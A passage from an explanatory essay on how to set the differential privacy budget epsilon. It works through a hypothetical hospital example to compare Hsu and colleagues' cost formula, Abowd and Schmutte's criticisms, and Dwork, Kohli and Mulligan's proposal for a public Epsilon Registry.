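Suppose each patient in the invented example already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a privacy harm that would cost $10,000, so the expected cost E is $10. Training could add at most $17 to E at an epsilon of 1 and $191 at an epsilon of 3. If the hospitals set B₀ at $200, the highest permitted epsilon is ln(21), or about 3.04.

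The hospitals could then meet the pooled accuracy target at an epsilon of 1, but not the target for each hospital, which requires an epsilon of 8. This result is useful because the committee must then accept more privacy risk, accept more missed diagnoses at the small hospital, find a better model or abandon the project. By contrast, Abowd and Schmutte's sum always has a best choice, even if that choice is unacceptable to one of the hospitals.

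The answer depends heavily on E, and Hsu and colleagues admit that there is no fully rigorous way to estimate it. In their examples, E ranges from $0.25 for film ratings to $254.80 for smoking habits. The smoking figure is high partly because an insurer could easily find out that someone smokes without the study. The method therefore requires the most compensation for some facts that are already easy to discover, so it seems a poor guide to how much harm the study itself does.

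The formula also fails at large budgets. At an epsilon of 8, the added cost in the hospital example is $29,800 per patient, three times the cost of the harm. Hsu and colleagues recognise that the cost should be capped but leave that refinement to later work.

This method accounts for patients diagnosed later only through the accuracy condition, which the researchers set. If the hospitals choose a pooled accuracy target, the 15-point loss at the small hospital does not affect the result. In a related criticism, Abowd and Schmutte argue that the method suits private transactions, where people are paid and can decline to take part, but does not count all the benefits of public statistics. Patients whose scans a hospital reuses without asking are in a similar position to residents who must answer the census.

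The 2016 survey *Decision Tree Classification with Differential Privacy* called this the first practical method for deciding how small epsilon needs to be. Such methods seem to have remained little used, since in 2026 *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* still called for practical examples of budgets set by rigorous methods.

In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) warns that abandoning differential privacy because a committee cannot agree on ε leads decision-makers to unsafe methods. The warning applies to hospitals, because removing names from scans also leaves some risk, and the hospitals would have no number to limit it.

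### Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan: publish every epsilon

Dwork and colleagues propose a public Epsilon Registry rather than a formula. Organisations would have to explain their settings there, so that others could learn from them and criticise weak protection. Their interviews showed why this might help. One organisation used an epsilon of 0.1 and admitted the choice was arbitrary, while another was considering values of 1, 2 and 4 over a year. Some had tested accuracy in simulations, and one had started from an earlier system's epsilon. Only one method started from protection, by working backwards from a possible attack.

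Each entry in the register would state:

- how information about one person could reach someone else;
- the unit of protection, such as one visit or a whole medical history;
- the epsilon for each unit;
- how fast the privacy loss accumulates;
- the total loss at which the organisation retires the data;
- the variant of differential privacy;
- the reasons for these choices.

Two systems with the same large epsilon can protect people very differently. Dwork and colleagues imagine a survey of how many people floss. One system could publish every named person's answer with very weak noise added, while another could publish only a total with very weak noise. Both might have an enormous epsilon, but the first would expose almost everyone. Small epsilons are much easier to compare because they limit what any attacker can learn in every system.

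They doubted that companies would disclose all this voluntarily, so they called for a law requiring it. They also accepted that most of the public would not understand the entries in the register, but experts, regulators and competitors could use them to challenge a weak setting.

For the two hospitals, an entry would record whether they chose an epsilon of 1 or 8, whether it covered a patient or an image, and how many times they could retrain the model. The entry might not show the loss at the small hospital, because the hospitals could complete every field while citing only a pooled loss of 2.3 points to justify an epsilon of 1. A medical register would therefore also need a field for the change in missed cases and false alarms at each hospital, with the number of cases behind each figure.

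A register could also spread bad choices. If hospitals copied the most common epsilon, an arbitrary value might become a standard. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) judged the methods that Dwork and colleagues reported from interviews to be similar to the Census Bureau's or even less principled. Requiring hospitals to give reasons for their choices would reduce this danger only if someone reviewed those reasons.

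The Epsilon Registry proposal has had some influence. *We Need a Standard* (2025), which works towards a privacy label for differential privacy, cites a "privacy deployments registry". In medicine, *mHealth Systems Need a Privacy-by-Design Approach*, a commentary on federated learning, mentions the Epsilon Registry as a way to help researchers choose sensible settings and calls for more work from specialists in medical data. A federation of hospitals could publish its own entry without waiting for a law, and could make publication a condition of each member's consent to the contract.
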